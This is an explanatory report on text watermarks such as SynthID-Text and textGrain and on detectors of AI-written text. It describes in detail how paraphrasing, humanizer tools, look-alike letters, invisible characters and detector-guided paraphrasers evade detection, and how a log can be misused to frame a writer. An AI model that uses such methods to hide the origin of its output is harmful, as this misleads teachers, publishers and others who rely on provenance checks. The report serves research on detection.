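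Aaronson's version applied this rule to sequences of five tokens, the new one and the four before it. A shorter sequence would make the mark less sensitive to edits, but the rule would choose the same words too often, making the pattern easier to notice. OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype, which Aaronson said could give a reasonable signal from a few hundred tokens. Researchers often call the design Gumbel watermarking. Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, proposes a new way to score the text and proves that it is close to the best possible, assuming for simplicity that the model's probabilities at each step are independent of those at other steps.

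### Holding a tournament

Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, introduced SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini. Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude. The design selects each token in a knockout tournament:

1. The key and the last four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary, with a separate set of scores for each round.
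2. The software draws candidates according to the model's ordinary probabilities. A tournament of three rounds needs eight candidates, and the same token can appear more than once.
3. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher score for that round advances, and a coin flip settles ties.
4. The winners meet in the next round, which uses the next set of scores. The last one left becomes the next token of the text.

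If the model is almost certain of a word, that word will usually fill all eight places and win regardless of its scores. But the scores can determine which word wins if "overcast" and "grey" are both likely.

Matches between two candidates leave the model's probabilities unchanged on average. When "overcast" is matched against "grey", each is equally likely to have the higher score, so each advances half of the time. Matches between three candidates would change the probabilities. Suppose two are "overcast" and one is "grey". "Grey" wins if it scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0, which happens a quarter of the time. It also wins a third of the ties, which happen half of the time. Its chance of advancing is therefore 5/12, compared with 1/3 if the winner were picked at random, so the less common word becomes more likely. Dathathri and colleagues offer this kind of tournament as an option for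 providers who want a stronger watermark and accept some loss of quality. Gemini uses two-candidate matches.

The detector averages the scores of a text's tokens over all the rounds. The average should be about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds, which gives 6,000 scores for a text of 200 tokens. Later rounds add less evidence than earlier ones, because each round leaves less randomness in the choice of token. With 30 rounds, drawing the candidates one by one would require more than a billion of them per token, so it is more efficient to compute the outcome from the probabilities. For one small model, the whole procedure increased generation time by 0.57%.

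At a false positive rate of 1%, SynthID-Text detected more texts of a given length than Aaronson's design did. Its advantage was largest when the model had little choice.

Repetition causes problems during writing as well as detection. When the same four tokens recur, they produce the same scores, which favour the same next token and can make the model repeat itself. SynthID-Text therefore draws the next token without the watermark if those four tokens have already appeared in the response.

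### Why length and choice matter

A longer text gives a clearer result because the excess of green tokens grows in proportion to length, while chance variation grows only with the square root of length. If 65% of the tokens are green, z equals 0.3 × √T, which is 2.1 for 50 tokens, 4.2 for 200 and 8.5 for 800. About one in 60 unmarked texts would reach a score of 2.1.

The share of green tokens depends on the text's entropy, which measures how much choice the model has. A choice between two equally likely words has an entropy of 1 bit, but if one of the words has a probability of 99%, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. The watermark can influence fewer choices when entropy is low. If only 55% of the tokens are green, a text needs about 1,800 tokens to reach the z of 4.2 that took 200 tokens at 65%.

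Aaronson proved a similar relationship for his own design. The number of tokens needed grows with 1/entropy² and with the logarithm of 1/error, where "error" is the acceptable chance of a wrong answer. If the average entropy halves, the detector needs four times as much text. Reducing the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the text needed.

Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work that has reached the word "Principia". The next word has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark can't affect the choice. Factual passages contain many such words and therefore carry less of the watermark than other prose.

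Proofreading leaves even less room for a watermark, because most of the words are the human writer's. Suppose a model corrects 20 tokens in an essay of 1,000. Even if all 20 corrections were green, the green-list test would be expected to count only 510 green tokens instead of 500. That gives a z of about 0.6, which about a quarter of unmarked texts would exceed. When Claude translates a human essay, however, it chooses every word, so the translation carries the watermark throughout.

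Code often has to be exact, and Anthropic says it generally carries less of the watermark than other text, although comments leave some freedom. Scott Aaronson is more optimistic in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* because programmers can choose variable names and spacing, and can write either "c=a+b" or "c=b+a". The two views are compatible, since a long program can contain many small choices even if most of its tokens are fixed.

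Better models may be harder to watermark. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, and that training on human feedback can increase this certainty. Detecting the watermark could therefore require longer texts. The same training may help style-based detectors, because it gives models recognisable habits.

### What Claude's watermark can show

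According to Anthropic, a positive result shows that Claude was probably involved, but not how. An essay that a person wrote and Claude translated can therefore get the same result as one Claude wrote. The watermark contains nothing that identifies the user, organisation or conversation.

A negative result doesn't rule out Claude, because the text may be too short or too predictable, or someone may have rewritten it. It may also come from a Claude model that didn't yet have the watermark. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic promises to mark text from launch for models released in the EU from 2 August 2026, and it is adding the watermark to older models. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) reports that Anthropic's list of marked models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 by 8 November.

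Blopig also suggests that a positive result could be misleading. If another company trained a model on a large amount of Claude's output, the model might learn a slight preference for the words that Anthropic's key favours, and its text might then weakly trigger the detector. It is unclear whether this effect would be large enough to measure.

### Does the watermark make the writing worse?

Dathathri and colleagues tested in Gemini whether the watermark affected the quality of responses. They sent a random share of users' queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. Across nearly 20 million responses, they compared how often users clicked thumbs-up and thumbs-down. With the watermark, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

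These rates are shares of the ratings that users chose to give, so they don't cover unrated responses. In a smaller controlled study, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked versions of an open Google model's answers to 3,000 questions. Their ratings showed no significant difference in grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

Critics doubt that such ratings can measure the quality of prose. In Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), the blogger John Gruber says that he wouldn't click thumbs-down because a chatbot wrote "bananas" where "pineapple" would have been better. This is a fair criticism of the Gemini test, which could reveal a broad decline in usefulness but might miss a slightly worse choice of words. It applies less to the side-by-side comparison, although those raters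 judged explanations, not literary prose.

Gruber mainly objects that word choice is never arbitrary. Anthropic had written that it usually matters little to the reader whether the weather is "overcast" or "grey". Gruber replies that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, and that "He leaped at the chance" is a different sentence from "He jumped at the opportunity". He wants a model to pick the best word every time, and argues that a watermark must sometimes make it pick a worse one. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* makes a similar point about human writers, who may choose a word because of their mood, their audience or a joke among friends.

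Defenders of the watermark answer that the model was already choosing at random. Raschka, in *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works*, gives a short passage with seven places where either of two words would fit, which makes 128 possible versions. An unmarked model might produce any of them. With the watermark, the key helps determine which one appears. Aaronson replies to Gruber that the supposed original was only "a cloud of probabilities". The bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Sean Goedecke make the same argument. Mowshowitz concedes that if a model always gave the same output, a watermark would have to make that output at least slightly worse.

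Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the designs. Gruber describes Claude's watermark as a system of green and red lists, which would push the model towards some words and away from others. Anthropic says its version changes only the source of the randomness. If so, the best word is, on average, as likely to appear as it would be without the watermark.

In Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026), Gruber accepts that random choice improves a model's prose. He still expects a watermark to do some harm, because its randomness serves a purpose other than quality. But if each word keeps the same probability, the purpose of the randomness doesn't affect the text. 404 Media comes close to accepting this, and concludes that it may really object to AI-generated writing altogether. The objection to a watermark's randomness is a stronger argument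 against choosing words by chance than against watermarks.

The watermark can still make a model's responses less varied from one another. A given context always produces the same scores under the same key, so the watermark favours the same words each time. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that this happens even in the configuration that preserves the quality of each response.

Desyatirikov looked for this effect in Claude without the key. He asked several models to write a phrase such as "I ate", then a 40-digit number, then one of four fruits. The numbers differed only in their last digit. On Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as marked, the average share of the most common fruit varied by 57 percentage points from one number to another. On Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, which were unmarked at the time, it varied by 7 and 12 points. After Anthropic listed Sonnet 5 as marked, its figure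 rose to 47 points, and the pattern resembled Fable's.

The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Haiku 4.5 showed no clear change after Anthropic listed it as watermarked, and an unwatermarked model from another company varied by 59 points in a similar test. Fable also refused 44% of the requests, and refused some numbers more often than others, which made the planned test inconclusive. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation. Finding the pattern took thousands of nearly identical requests, so a person reading a single response would be unlikely to notice it.

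## Can rewriting defeat detectors that judge by style?

Rewriting can hide AI text from a style-based detector, but its success depends on the rewriter and on what the detector has learned to recognise. A single pass through a paraphrasing model is much less effective against today's detectors than it was against those of 2023. Commercial humanizers, and writers who can test drafts against a detector, still evade detection often enough that passing a detector is weak evidence that a human wrote the text.

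### Rewriting without access to a detector

The simplest paraphrase attack requires only the AI text and a second model to reword it. Krishna and colleagues built such a model, DIPPER, in 2023. They trained it on 6.3 million pairs of passages from different English translations of the same foreign novels, since two translators usually word the same paragraph differently.

They then had DIPPER rewrite continuations of Wikipedia passages by GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. At a false positive rate of 1%, DetectGPT caught 70.3% of the originals but only 4.6% of the most heavily rewritten versions. About 94% of those versions kept roughly the same meaning, according to an automatic measure with a standard based on how similar human translations are to each other.

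The other style-based detectors had lower detection rates to begin with. Rewriting reduced GPTZero's rate from 13.9% to 1.2% and that of OpenAI's withdrawn classifier from 21.6% to 14.8%. On GPT-3.5's long answers to questions, rewriting barely affected the OpenAI classifier, which caught 40.5% before and 38.1% after. The experiment showed that paraphrasing could defeat a likelihood test, but it revealed less about trained classifiers, because the ones available missed most AI text even before rewriting.

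*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* found a similar difference using a much smaller paraphraser. After another GPT-2 model rewrote news-style passages once, DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.598. At a false positive rate of 1%, the share of passages caught by an older OpenAI classifier fell only from 100% to about 92%. OpenAI had trained that classifier on GPT-2's output, which made these passages easy to detect.

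As a defence, Krishna and colleagues proposed matching texts against a provider's log, which they tried searching in two ways. One compared numerical representations of meaning. The other used BM25, a standard search formula that looks for shared words and gives rare ones more weight. In a small log, BM25 found 97.8% of GPT-2 XL's most heavily rewritten answers, compared with 87.7% for the search by meaning. Names and technical terms probably survive paraphrase well enough to identify a text.

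The search needed about 50 tokens of text to work well, and with only 20 it found less than a quarter of the paraphrases. Krishna and colleagues estimated that a log of ChatGPT's output would need 5 terabytes a month and that one search would take 130 seconds on a laptop, so storage and computing are not the main obstacles. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* presents a theorem that limits detection as AI writing comes to resemble human writing. Krishna and colleagues argue that the theorem doesn't apply to searching a log, because the search looks for matching content and doesn't depend on differences in style.

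Five rounds of paraphrase evaded the log much more often than one round did, but each extra round could also add errors. Crowd workers rated text that DIPPER had paraphrased one to five times. About 70% of the versions scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for keeping the content, and 89% did so for grammar and quality, but only 35% got a perfect score. A question-answering model was right 95.5% of the time using passages paraphrased five times, compared with 97% using the originals. The paraphrases usually kept the gist, but a writer who cared about details would have had to check them.

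A log can also help someone frame an innocent writer. A person who has an essay that a student wrote alone can ask the provider's model to paraphrase it, which puts a close match in the log. This worked every time the same researchers tried it.

### What survives repeated rewriting

A paraphrase by a language model is itself AI-generated text, so a detector might recognise the paraphraser even when it can no longer recognise the original model. Zha, Min and Shanu (2025) tested this in *PADBen* with 11 detectors, comparing human sentences with AI sentences, both as first written and after three rounds of paraphrase.

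The best detector was RADAR, a classifier trained against a paraphraser that was learning to fool it. When RADAR had to pick the AI sentence from a pair, its AUROC was 0.910 before the repeated rewriting and 0.909 after it. When it judged sentences singly, its AUROC was about 0.80 both before and after. The AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT, a likelihood test, fell from 0.787 to 0.606 on pairs. The rewriting therefore removed much of what the likelihood test measured, but almost nothing that RADAR had learned to recognise.

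RADAR still couldn't have supported an accusation. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught only about 6% of the individual AI-written sentences, whether or not a paraphraser had rewritten them.

None of the detectors could reliably tell whether a paraphrased sentence was originally written by a human or an AI. RADAR's AUROC on single sentences was 0.63, and most of the others were close to chance. An article stolen from a journalist and one written by a chatbot could get the same result after a model paraphrases them. A flag on such a text suggests that a model chose the words, but it is poor evidence of who wrote the original.

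### Higher scores, fewer texts caught

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors on texts that DIPPER had paraphrased once. The texts came from RAID, a public benchmark that includes output from 11 language models. AUROC rose for five of the detectors, which would normally mean that paraphrasing had made AI text easier to detect. But all nine caught fewer AI texts at the cutoff that flagged 1% of unaltered human texts.

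Most of the nine detectors are likelihood tests. Fast-DetectGPT appears three times because its results depend on the language model that supplies the probabilities. Lastde measures how word probabilities vary through a text, and log-rank uses each word's position in the model's list of likely words.

| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after | Detection rate before | Detection rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
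| Binoculars | 0.854 | 0.935 | 74% | 68% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.828 | 0.913 | 69% | 59% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 0.763 | 0.907 | 58% | 53% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 0.725 | 0.849 | 38% | 26% |
| Lastde | 0.840 | 0.814 | 41% | 18% |
| Log-likelihood | 0.752 | 0.693 | 21% | 6% |
| Log-rank | 0.771 | 0.708 | 23% | 7% |
| RADAR | 0.874 | 0.857 | 24% | 21% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 0.724 | 0.814 | 23% | 19% |

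The figures for Binoculars show how both changes can happen at once. Before paraphrase, 74% of the AI texts scored above the cutoff, and so above at least 99% of human texts. The overall AUROC of 0.854 implies that the other 26% scored above about 45% of human texts on average, which is no better than chance. After paraphrase, only 68% of the AI texts scored above the cutoff, but the overall AUROC rose because the remaining 32% now scored above about 80% of human texts on average.

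DIPPER made the AI texts, which came from very different models, more alike. Before the rewriting, Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.000 on ChatGPT's texts but only 0.430 on those from MPT, an older model, when MPT's words were sampled at random. After DIPPER rewrote them all in its own style, many low scores rose, while some of the highest fell below the cutoff. This raised the AUROC, but a school using only a strict cutoff would have caught fewer AI essays.

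Researchers testing paraphrase usually rewrite only the AI texts. Shill and Nandi rewrote the human ones too, and Binoculars then flagged 14% of them at the cutoff that had flagged 1% before the rewriting. Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo flagged 20%. After DIPPER had paraphrased both the human and AI texts, the AUROC for Binoculars was 0.81, lower than before any rewriting. Whether the 14% that Binoculars flagged are false positives depends on whether the rule being enforced allows a person's writing to be reworded by a model.

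Plain paraphrase can even make text easier to detect at a strict cutoff. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) found that, at a false positive rate of 1%, it increased detection by about 9% for RADAR and 15% for Fast-DetectGPT. Shill and Nandi saw modest decreases for the same two detectors, perhaps because they used different texts. Neither group saw a collapse like DetectGPT's in 2023.

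Shill and Nandi also tested whether examiners could improve detection by paraphrasing a suspect text five times and scoring the paraphrases. This made detection worse. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.95 on the suspect texts to 0.81 on their paraphrases, which mostly had the paraphraser's style.

### Edits that a reader can't see

In the same tests, some changes to individual characters lowered detection rates far more than paraphrasing did. Replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 16%, while paraphrasing cut it to 68%. Inserting invisible characters cut the rate from 69% to 6% for Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo, and from 23% to zero for the RoBERTa classifier. Neither attack requires access to a detector, and both leave the text looking the same to a reader.

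These edits are so effective because a detector processes character codes, and a Latin "a" has a different code from its Cyrillic look-alike. A word that contains the wrong letter no longer matches its usual token, so the software splits it into odd fragments. The probabilities of those fragments are little help in determining who wrote the sentence. A paraphrase, by contrast, still consists of ordinary words, and their pattern can help identify the writer.

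The same edits can also make human writing look machine-made. When invisible characters were added to human texts, the log-likelihood test flagged 98% of them and Binoculars flagged 62%. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 2% of these texts when it used GPT-Neo, but 99.9% when it used a larger pair of models, even though the larger pair did better on unaltered text. Shill and Nandi point out that formatting can introduce such changes into people's own writing.

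Cleaning the text before scoring it repairs nearly all of this damage. Shill and Nandi removed the invisible characters, replaced look-alike letters with the usual ones and collapsed repeated spaces. Removing the invisible characters restored 97% of the affected texts exactly, and every detector returned to its normal performance on them. The log-likelihood test's false positive rate fell from 98% back to 1%. Replacing look-alike letters brought detection back to between 86% and 104% of its original level. But the table of replacements has to be short, because a much longer official list altered 15% of untouched texts and led four detectors to flag more human writing.

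Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, also found that cleaning works if it is done to the suspect text before scoring. Without that step, a version of their classifier trained on cleaned text caught 11% of AI texts with look-alike letters and 1% of those with invisible characters. Their best version, which included that step, caught 97% of both. They trained it on uncleaned text because cleaning the training examples had removed the edits that the classifier needed to learn about. Paraphrased texts remained harder to detect, and the different versions caught 76% to 90% of them.

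Synonyms are a more lasting problem, because no table can show which word the writer replaced. Shill and Nandi tested texts in which about a fifth of the words had been swapped for synonyms. By an automatic measure, these texts were closer in meaning to the originals than DIPPER's paraphrases were, yet Binoculars' detection rate fell from 74% to 30%. Replacing words with less likely synonyms removes much of what a likelihood test measures. The detection rates of the two trained classifiers fell much less, from 24% to 16% and from 23% to 17%, but they had caught few of the texts to begin with.

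### What humanizers do to a text

Humanizer companies advertise mostly to students, though some also target marketers who publish AI-written blog posts. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools. All three authors work for Pangram Labs, so they had a commercial interest in showing that a detector could catch humanized text. They found that some humanizers were just language models instructed to write in a conversational tone or at a college level.

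The researchers sorted the tools by the quality of their output, not by how well they evaded detection. Eight produced fluent text that kept the original's tone. Four made the writing worse but preserved the message, for example by reducing a university essay to a middle-school level. The other seven often garbled the text, and some added invented citations or rows of question marks.

Masrour and colleagues then used GPT-4o to compare the fluency of original passages and their humanized versions. It rated the humanized version more fluent 26% of the time for the best tools, 15% for the middle group and 3% for the worst. By this measure, even the best tools usually made the prose less fluent, though GPT-4o may be biased towards the style of AI text.

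To improve their detector, the researchers added humanized text from only the better tools to its training data. They humanized both AI and human documents and kept the original labels, so that the detector would learn to ignore the effects of humanizing. Humanized texts made up only 0.68% of the data, but the researchers trained the detector on each one 18 times as often as on an ordinary example.

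The test used essays by school and university students, many of them learning English, and AI essays on the same topics. With every detector set to a 5% false positive rate, the retrained detector caught 98.3% of the humanized AI essays. The same detector without the extra training caught 95.7%, GPTZero 60.0% and Binoculars 28.2%. On AI texts from RAID with words replaced by synonyms, the retrained detector caught 97.0% and Binoculars 43.5%. The results support the idea that trained classifiers resist rewriting better than likelihood tests do.

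Retraining also raised the false positive rate, which the comparison at 5% does not show. At the default cutoff, the detection rate on humanized essays rose from 73.1% to 97.5%, but the false positive rate rose from 0.27% to 3.4%. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 essays are humanized AI text and people wrote the rest. The original detector would flag 731 AI essays and 24 human ones. The retrained one would flag 975 AI essays and 306 human ones, so the share of correct flags would fall from 97% to 76%. Training on all the humanizers, including the worst, pushed the false positive rate to 6%, perhaps because a detector trained on clumsy AI text also flags clumsy human writing.

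### Writers who can use the detector's answers

An adaptive attacker also knows how a detector scores a text. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, the researchers produced ten paraphrases of each passage and kept the one with the lowest score. This reduced the detection rate of OpenAI's older classifier to 80%, from 92% after one blind paraphrase. The gain was modest, and the researchers used a small paraphraser that did not learn from failed attempts.

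Masrour and colleagues tested an attacker who learns from the detector's errors. They collected humanized essays that their retrained detector had missed and trained a version of GPT-4o on them to rewrite other AI essays in the same way. The attacker needs the detector's results on many texts and access to a commercial training service. On 2,000 new essays, the detection rate at the default cutoff fell from 100% to 93.2%. At the looser cutoff, which allowed 5% false positives, the detector still caught all of them. GPT-4o rated the rewritten essays more fluent than the originals only 14% of the time, about the same as for a mediocre humanizer.

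In the experiment, one round of training against this detector wasn't enough to defeat it. But the company designed the attack on its own product and stopped after one round. A real attacker could collect the essays that got through and train again.

Other researchers have built much stronger attacks, though not against this detector. Cheng and colleagues used an openly available OpenAI classifier to guide a paraphrasing model. At a false positive rate of 1%, this reduced detection by an average of 87.88% across a range of detectors. *StealthRL* (2026) trained a paraphraser against several detectors at once and reduced the average detection rate to 2.4% at the same false positive rate. The paraphraser also worked against two detectors that were not used in its training.

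A detector can resist such training if it measures something that the attacker didn't target. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025) tests a detector that compares a text's style with 100 samples from the suspected model, using features developed to tell human authors apart. Training language models to fool Fast-DetectGPT lowered that detector's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.35, but lowered the style comparison's only from 0.97 to 0.96. Training the models against the style comparison itself also left its AUROC at 0.96.

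According to the researchers, this is because there is no single human style to imitate. A model that learns only to sound less like a machine does not learn to write like any particular person. They therefore built a paraphraser that imitates a specific author from 16 samples, and trained it to evade a detector. On single texts, it evaded every detector they tried, including the style comparison. Mady and colleagues expect models adapted to one person's writing to be even harder to detect by style.

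But even the style-imitating paraphraser left traces that became detectable when the researchers pooled several documents. Such a trace can be smaller in a single text than the ordinary variation between human writers, but over many texts the chance differences partly cancel out and the trace remains. Pooling could help a platform examining an account with hundreds of posts, or a teacher with a term's worth of essays, but not a judge with one competition entry.

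### How current commercial detectors cope

Tests of humanizers against commercial detectors disagree widely. When Jabarian and Imas ran AI texts through one humanizer in 2025, Pangram missed at most 5% in any genre. In August 2026, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reported much higher miss rates with a different humanizer. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each of 642 published abstracts in three ways, with varying amounts of source material. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram missed 13.5% of the AI versions before humanizing and 96.6% after. GPTZero missed 38.4% before and 96.1% after.

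The same detectors had made no errors on unaltered AI text in *Synthetic Sources* a few months earlier. Humanizing the text also lowered the correlation between Pangram's and GPTZero's scores from about 0.7 to between 0.1 and 0.2. Checking with a second detector would have helped little, since both missed nearly all of the humanized text.

Pangram flagged 80% of the recent abstracts that Gemini had refined using only the abstract, but just 3.4% of the fully generated versions that had gone through the humanizer. A researcher who openly lets a model polish an abstract may run a greater risk of being flagged than one who disguises a fully generated one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Pangram, because the polishing request went beyond correcting grammar and asked for better, more human-sounding prose, which some journals might forbid. The researchers also didn't check whether the humanized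 abstracts still made scientific sense.

A broader test suggests that success depends heavily on the humanizer. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard from October 2026, on which 11 commercial humanizers had each rewritten 33 AI texts. Seven commercial detectors estimated the probability that a human had written each result. The humanizers' average scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.96. Eight of the 11 averaged at least 0.69, so most of them usually got past the detectors.

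The humanizer with the average of 0.13 came from the same company as the humanizer that defeated Pangram and GPTZero in the August test. Pangram and GPTZero may have retrained their detectors in the meantime. But the two tests also used different kinds of text, and possibly different versions or settings of the humanizer, so they don't prove that the detectors caught up. They do show that a result for one humanizer on one kind of text doesn't reliably predict results for other humanizers or other kinds of text.

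Humanizing can make AI text easier for a likelihood test to recognise. Wang and colleagues had models rewrite passages from US federal agencies in stereotypical AI prose, then ran the results through an open humanizer. The AUROC of Binoculars, a likelihood test, rose from 0.54 to 0.65. Jev, a general-purpose model that assigns probabilities to a set of answers, had an AUROC of 0.94 before humanizing and 0.86 after. But at a cutoff of 0.5, Jev flagged 24% of the human originals, far too many for a school to rely on it.

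### Which side has the advantage?

Writers usually have the advantage of acting after the detector is built, so they can keep revising a text until it passes before they submit it. A teacher receives only the final version and never learns how many drafts failed.

Detector makers and humanizer companies can study each other's tools. Masrour and colleagues bought one-month subscriptions to humanizers and used the output to train their detector. Humanizer companies can run their output through public detectors. A detector's maker could restrict access, but this would help only partly, because Cheng and colleagues found that attacks developed using one detector often work on others. The writer may not know which detector an examiner will use or how recently its maker has updated it.

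Rewriting is cheap. Wang and colleagues spent $0.58 on computing time to produce 368 rewrites with the open humanizer and run several detectors, or less than a fifth of a cent per rewrite. Checking a document with Pangram 4.1 cost about 38 cents at the prices in *Frontier models need only one text*. Commercial humanizers charge subscriptions, but a student with one essay to disguise needs only one subscription.

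The greater harm is to accuracy. Twenty of the leaderboard's source texts contained a number, a name or a passage in quotation marks that Wang and colleagues could check. Each of the 11 humanizers changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of those texts. Many of the altered quotations were only sample phrases or questions; for names and numbers alone, the range was 11% to 58%. An automatic checker produced these figures, and a minority of the changes it reported were not real errors.

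The humanizers that evaded detection better did not clearly make more errors. The two that evaded detection least still altered details in 45% and 55% of the texts, and the open humanizer kept at least 97% of the names and numbers in the federal passages. Evasion therefore does not require this damage, and better tools may reduce it. The errors matter much less to a spammer, who can ignore a wrong date, than to a student, whose teacher can check an altered quotation without a detector.

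Examiners can benefit from waiting, because a writer can't revise a text after submitting it. A university that keeps students' essays can recheck them with a newer detector, much as Masrour and colleagues scored the same humanized essays before and after retraining a detector. The threat of rechecking may deter someone whose degree or literary prize could be withdrawn years later, but it does little to deter people who write fake reviews or propaganda posts, which have their effect within days.

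Rechecking also exposes honest writers to new errors. If a university tests its archive with four successive detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate and independent errors, they will flag nearly 4% of the human-written essays at least once. Detectors that make similar mistakes would add fewer new false flags. But a newer detector may have a higher false positive rate, as Masrour and colleagues' did at its default cutoff. A graduate accused years later may also no longer have the drafts that could prove who wrote the essay.

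## How much editing does a watermark survive, and can it be forged?

OpenAI's tests of its text watermark, textGrain, show that editing can quickly weaken the signal. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, at a target false positive rate of 1%. After a quarter of the words were changed, the detection rate was 17%. OpenAI may not have used the same passages for both tests, so the drop from 80% to 17% is only a rough measure of the effect of editing.

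Two hundred tokens is about 150 English words, or one long paragraph. OpenAI reported "substantially lower" detection rates for mathematics and other content that allows little choice of words. The watermark also mostly disappears in translation, which replaces nearly every token. Code is probably difficult too, since *Mark My Words* (Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) found that the watermarks of that time worked poorly on code, although the green-list design could be detected in fewer than 100 tokens of ordinary prose.

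### How strong the signal is before editing

textGrain uses its key to divide the vocabulary into blocks, much as a green list does, but leaves each token's probability unchanged on average. It also caps the share of the model's randomness that the key may replace, so that repeated requests can still get different answers. A lower cap makes the answers more varied and the watermark weaker.

Tests by competitors suggest that textGrain is about as easy to detect as similar designs. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) compared Meta's new watermark with several others on 200-token answers from a small open model. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the tests detected 89% of the answers marked with textGrain, 89% with Google's SynthID-Text and 91% with Meta's watermark, a difference within the margin of error. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detection rates of 91% to 95%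 for Mistral's watermark on 256-token outputs, higher than for textGrain. These rates exceed OpenAI's 80% despite the stricter cutoff, perhaps because OpenAI's models concentrate probability on fewer words than the models in these tests.

Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model, can weaken the watermark before anyone edits the text. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them and replaces some. Replacements made up about a third of the text in Meta's experiments, and in older designs they either lose the watermark or carry it under a different key. In Meta's comparison, this lowered the detection rate from 89% to 67% for textGrain and to 50% for SynthID-Text. With textGrain's own version of the procedure, the rate was 84%, but the model produced 5% fewer tokens per round. The rate for Meta's design fell only from 91% to 89%.

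### Why a few edits do so much damage

A watermark detector checks each token against the tokens before it, so changing one word can spoil several checks. The 200-token green-list text in the earlier example had 130 green tokens, 30 more than expected by chance, giving a z-score of 4.2. Suppose someone who doesn't know the lists replaces a random quarter of the tokens. If each list depends on one preceding token, a check stays intact only if the token and the one before it are both unchanged, which has a probability of 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. Each spoiled check has a 50% chance of finding a green token, so the expected surplus falls from 30 green tokens to about 17, and the z-score falls to about 2.4.

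If each list depends on four preceding tokens, a check stays intact only if all five tokens are unchanged. That leaves 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of the checks intact, and z falls to about 1.0. About one in six unmarked texts scores that high. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector would catch about half of the edited texts in the one-token design and fewer than a tenth in the four-token design.

The table also includes a design whose lists never change, so replacing a token affects only that token's check. The last column shows how long an edited text would have to be to reach a z of 4.2 again.

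| Preceding tokens that set the list | Checks left intact | z for 200 tokens | z for 800 tokens | Tokens needed for z = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed list) | 75% | 3.2 | 6.4 | about 360 |
| One | 56% | 2.4 | 4.8 | about 630 |
| Four | 24% | 1.0 | 2.0 | about 3,600 |

Four times as much text doubles z in every row, just as it does for unedited text.

These figures are illustrative and don't model textGrain, which scores tokens differently. They also depend on where the edits fall. If the writer replaces 50 consecutive tokens, the four-token design loses at most 54 checks, and z is still about 3.1. Rewriting one part of an essay therefore does much less damage to the watermark than changing every fourth word throughout.

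Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, analyse edited text in a similar way. In their model, edits leave a share ε of the positions watermarked, and Δ is the probability that the model picks something other than its likeliest token. They ask how fast both can shrink, as a text of n tokens gets longer, before detection becomes impossible. If ε shrinks in proportion to n^(−p) and Δ in proportion to n^(−q), the basic version of textGrain is detectable when

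2p + 2q < 1

while Aaronson's design is detectable when

2p + q < 1

With p = 0.2 and q = 0.4, the left-hand sides are 1.2 and 0.8, so only Aaronson's watermark remains detectable. But if the model's freedom of choice does not shrink as the text gets longer, q is zero and the two conditions are the same. textGrain's disadvantage therefore applies to very predictable text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute this disadvantage to a detail of textGrain's construction, and show that another design can preserve as much randomness and remain detectable where textGrain is not.

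When a fixed share of a text remains watermarked, the detector proposed for textGrain provably improves with length more slowly than the best possible one. In Mistral's experiments, its detector found more of the responses marked with Meta's earlier watermark, TextSeal, than Meta's official detector did on the same responses. Providers might therefore be able to recover some of the signal from edited text by using better detectors, without changing their watermarks.

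### How much text makes up for a rewrite

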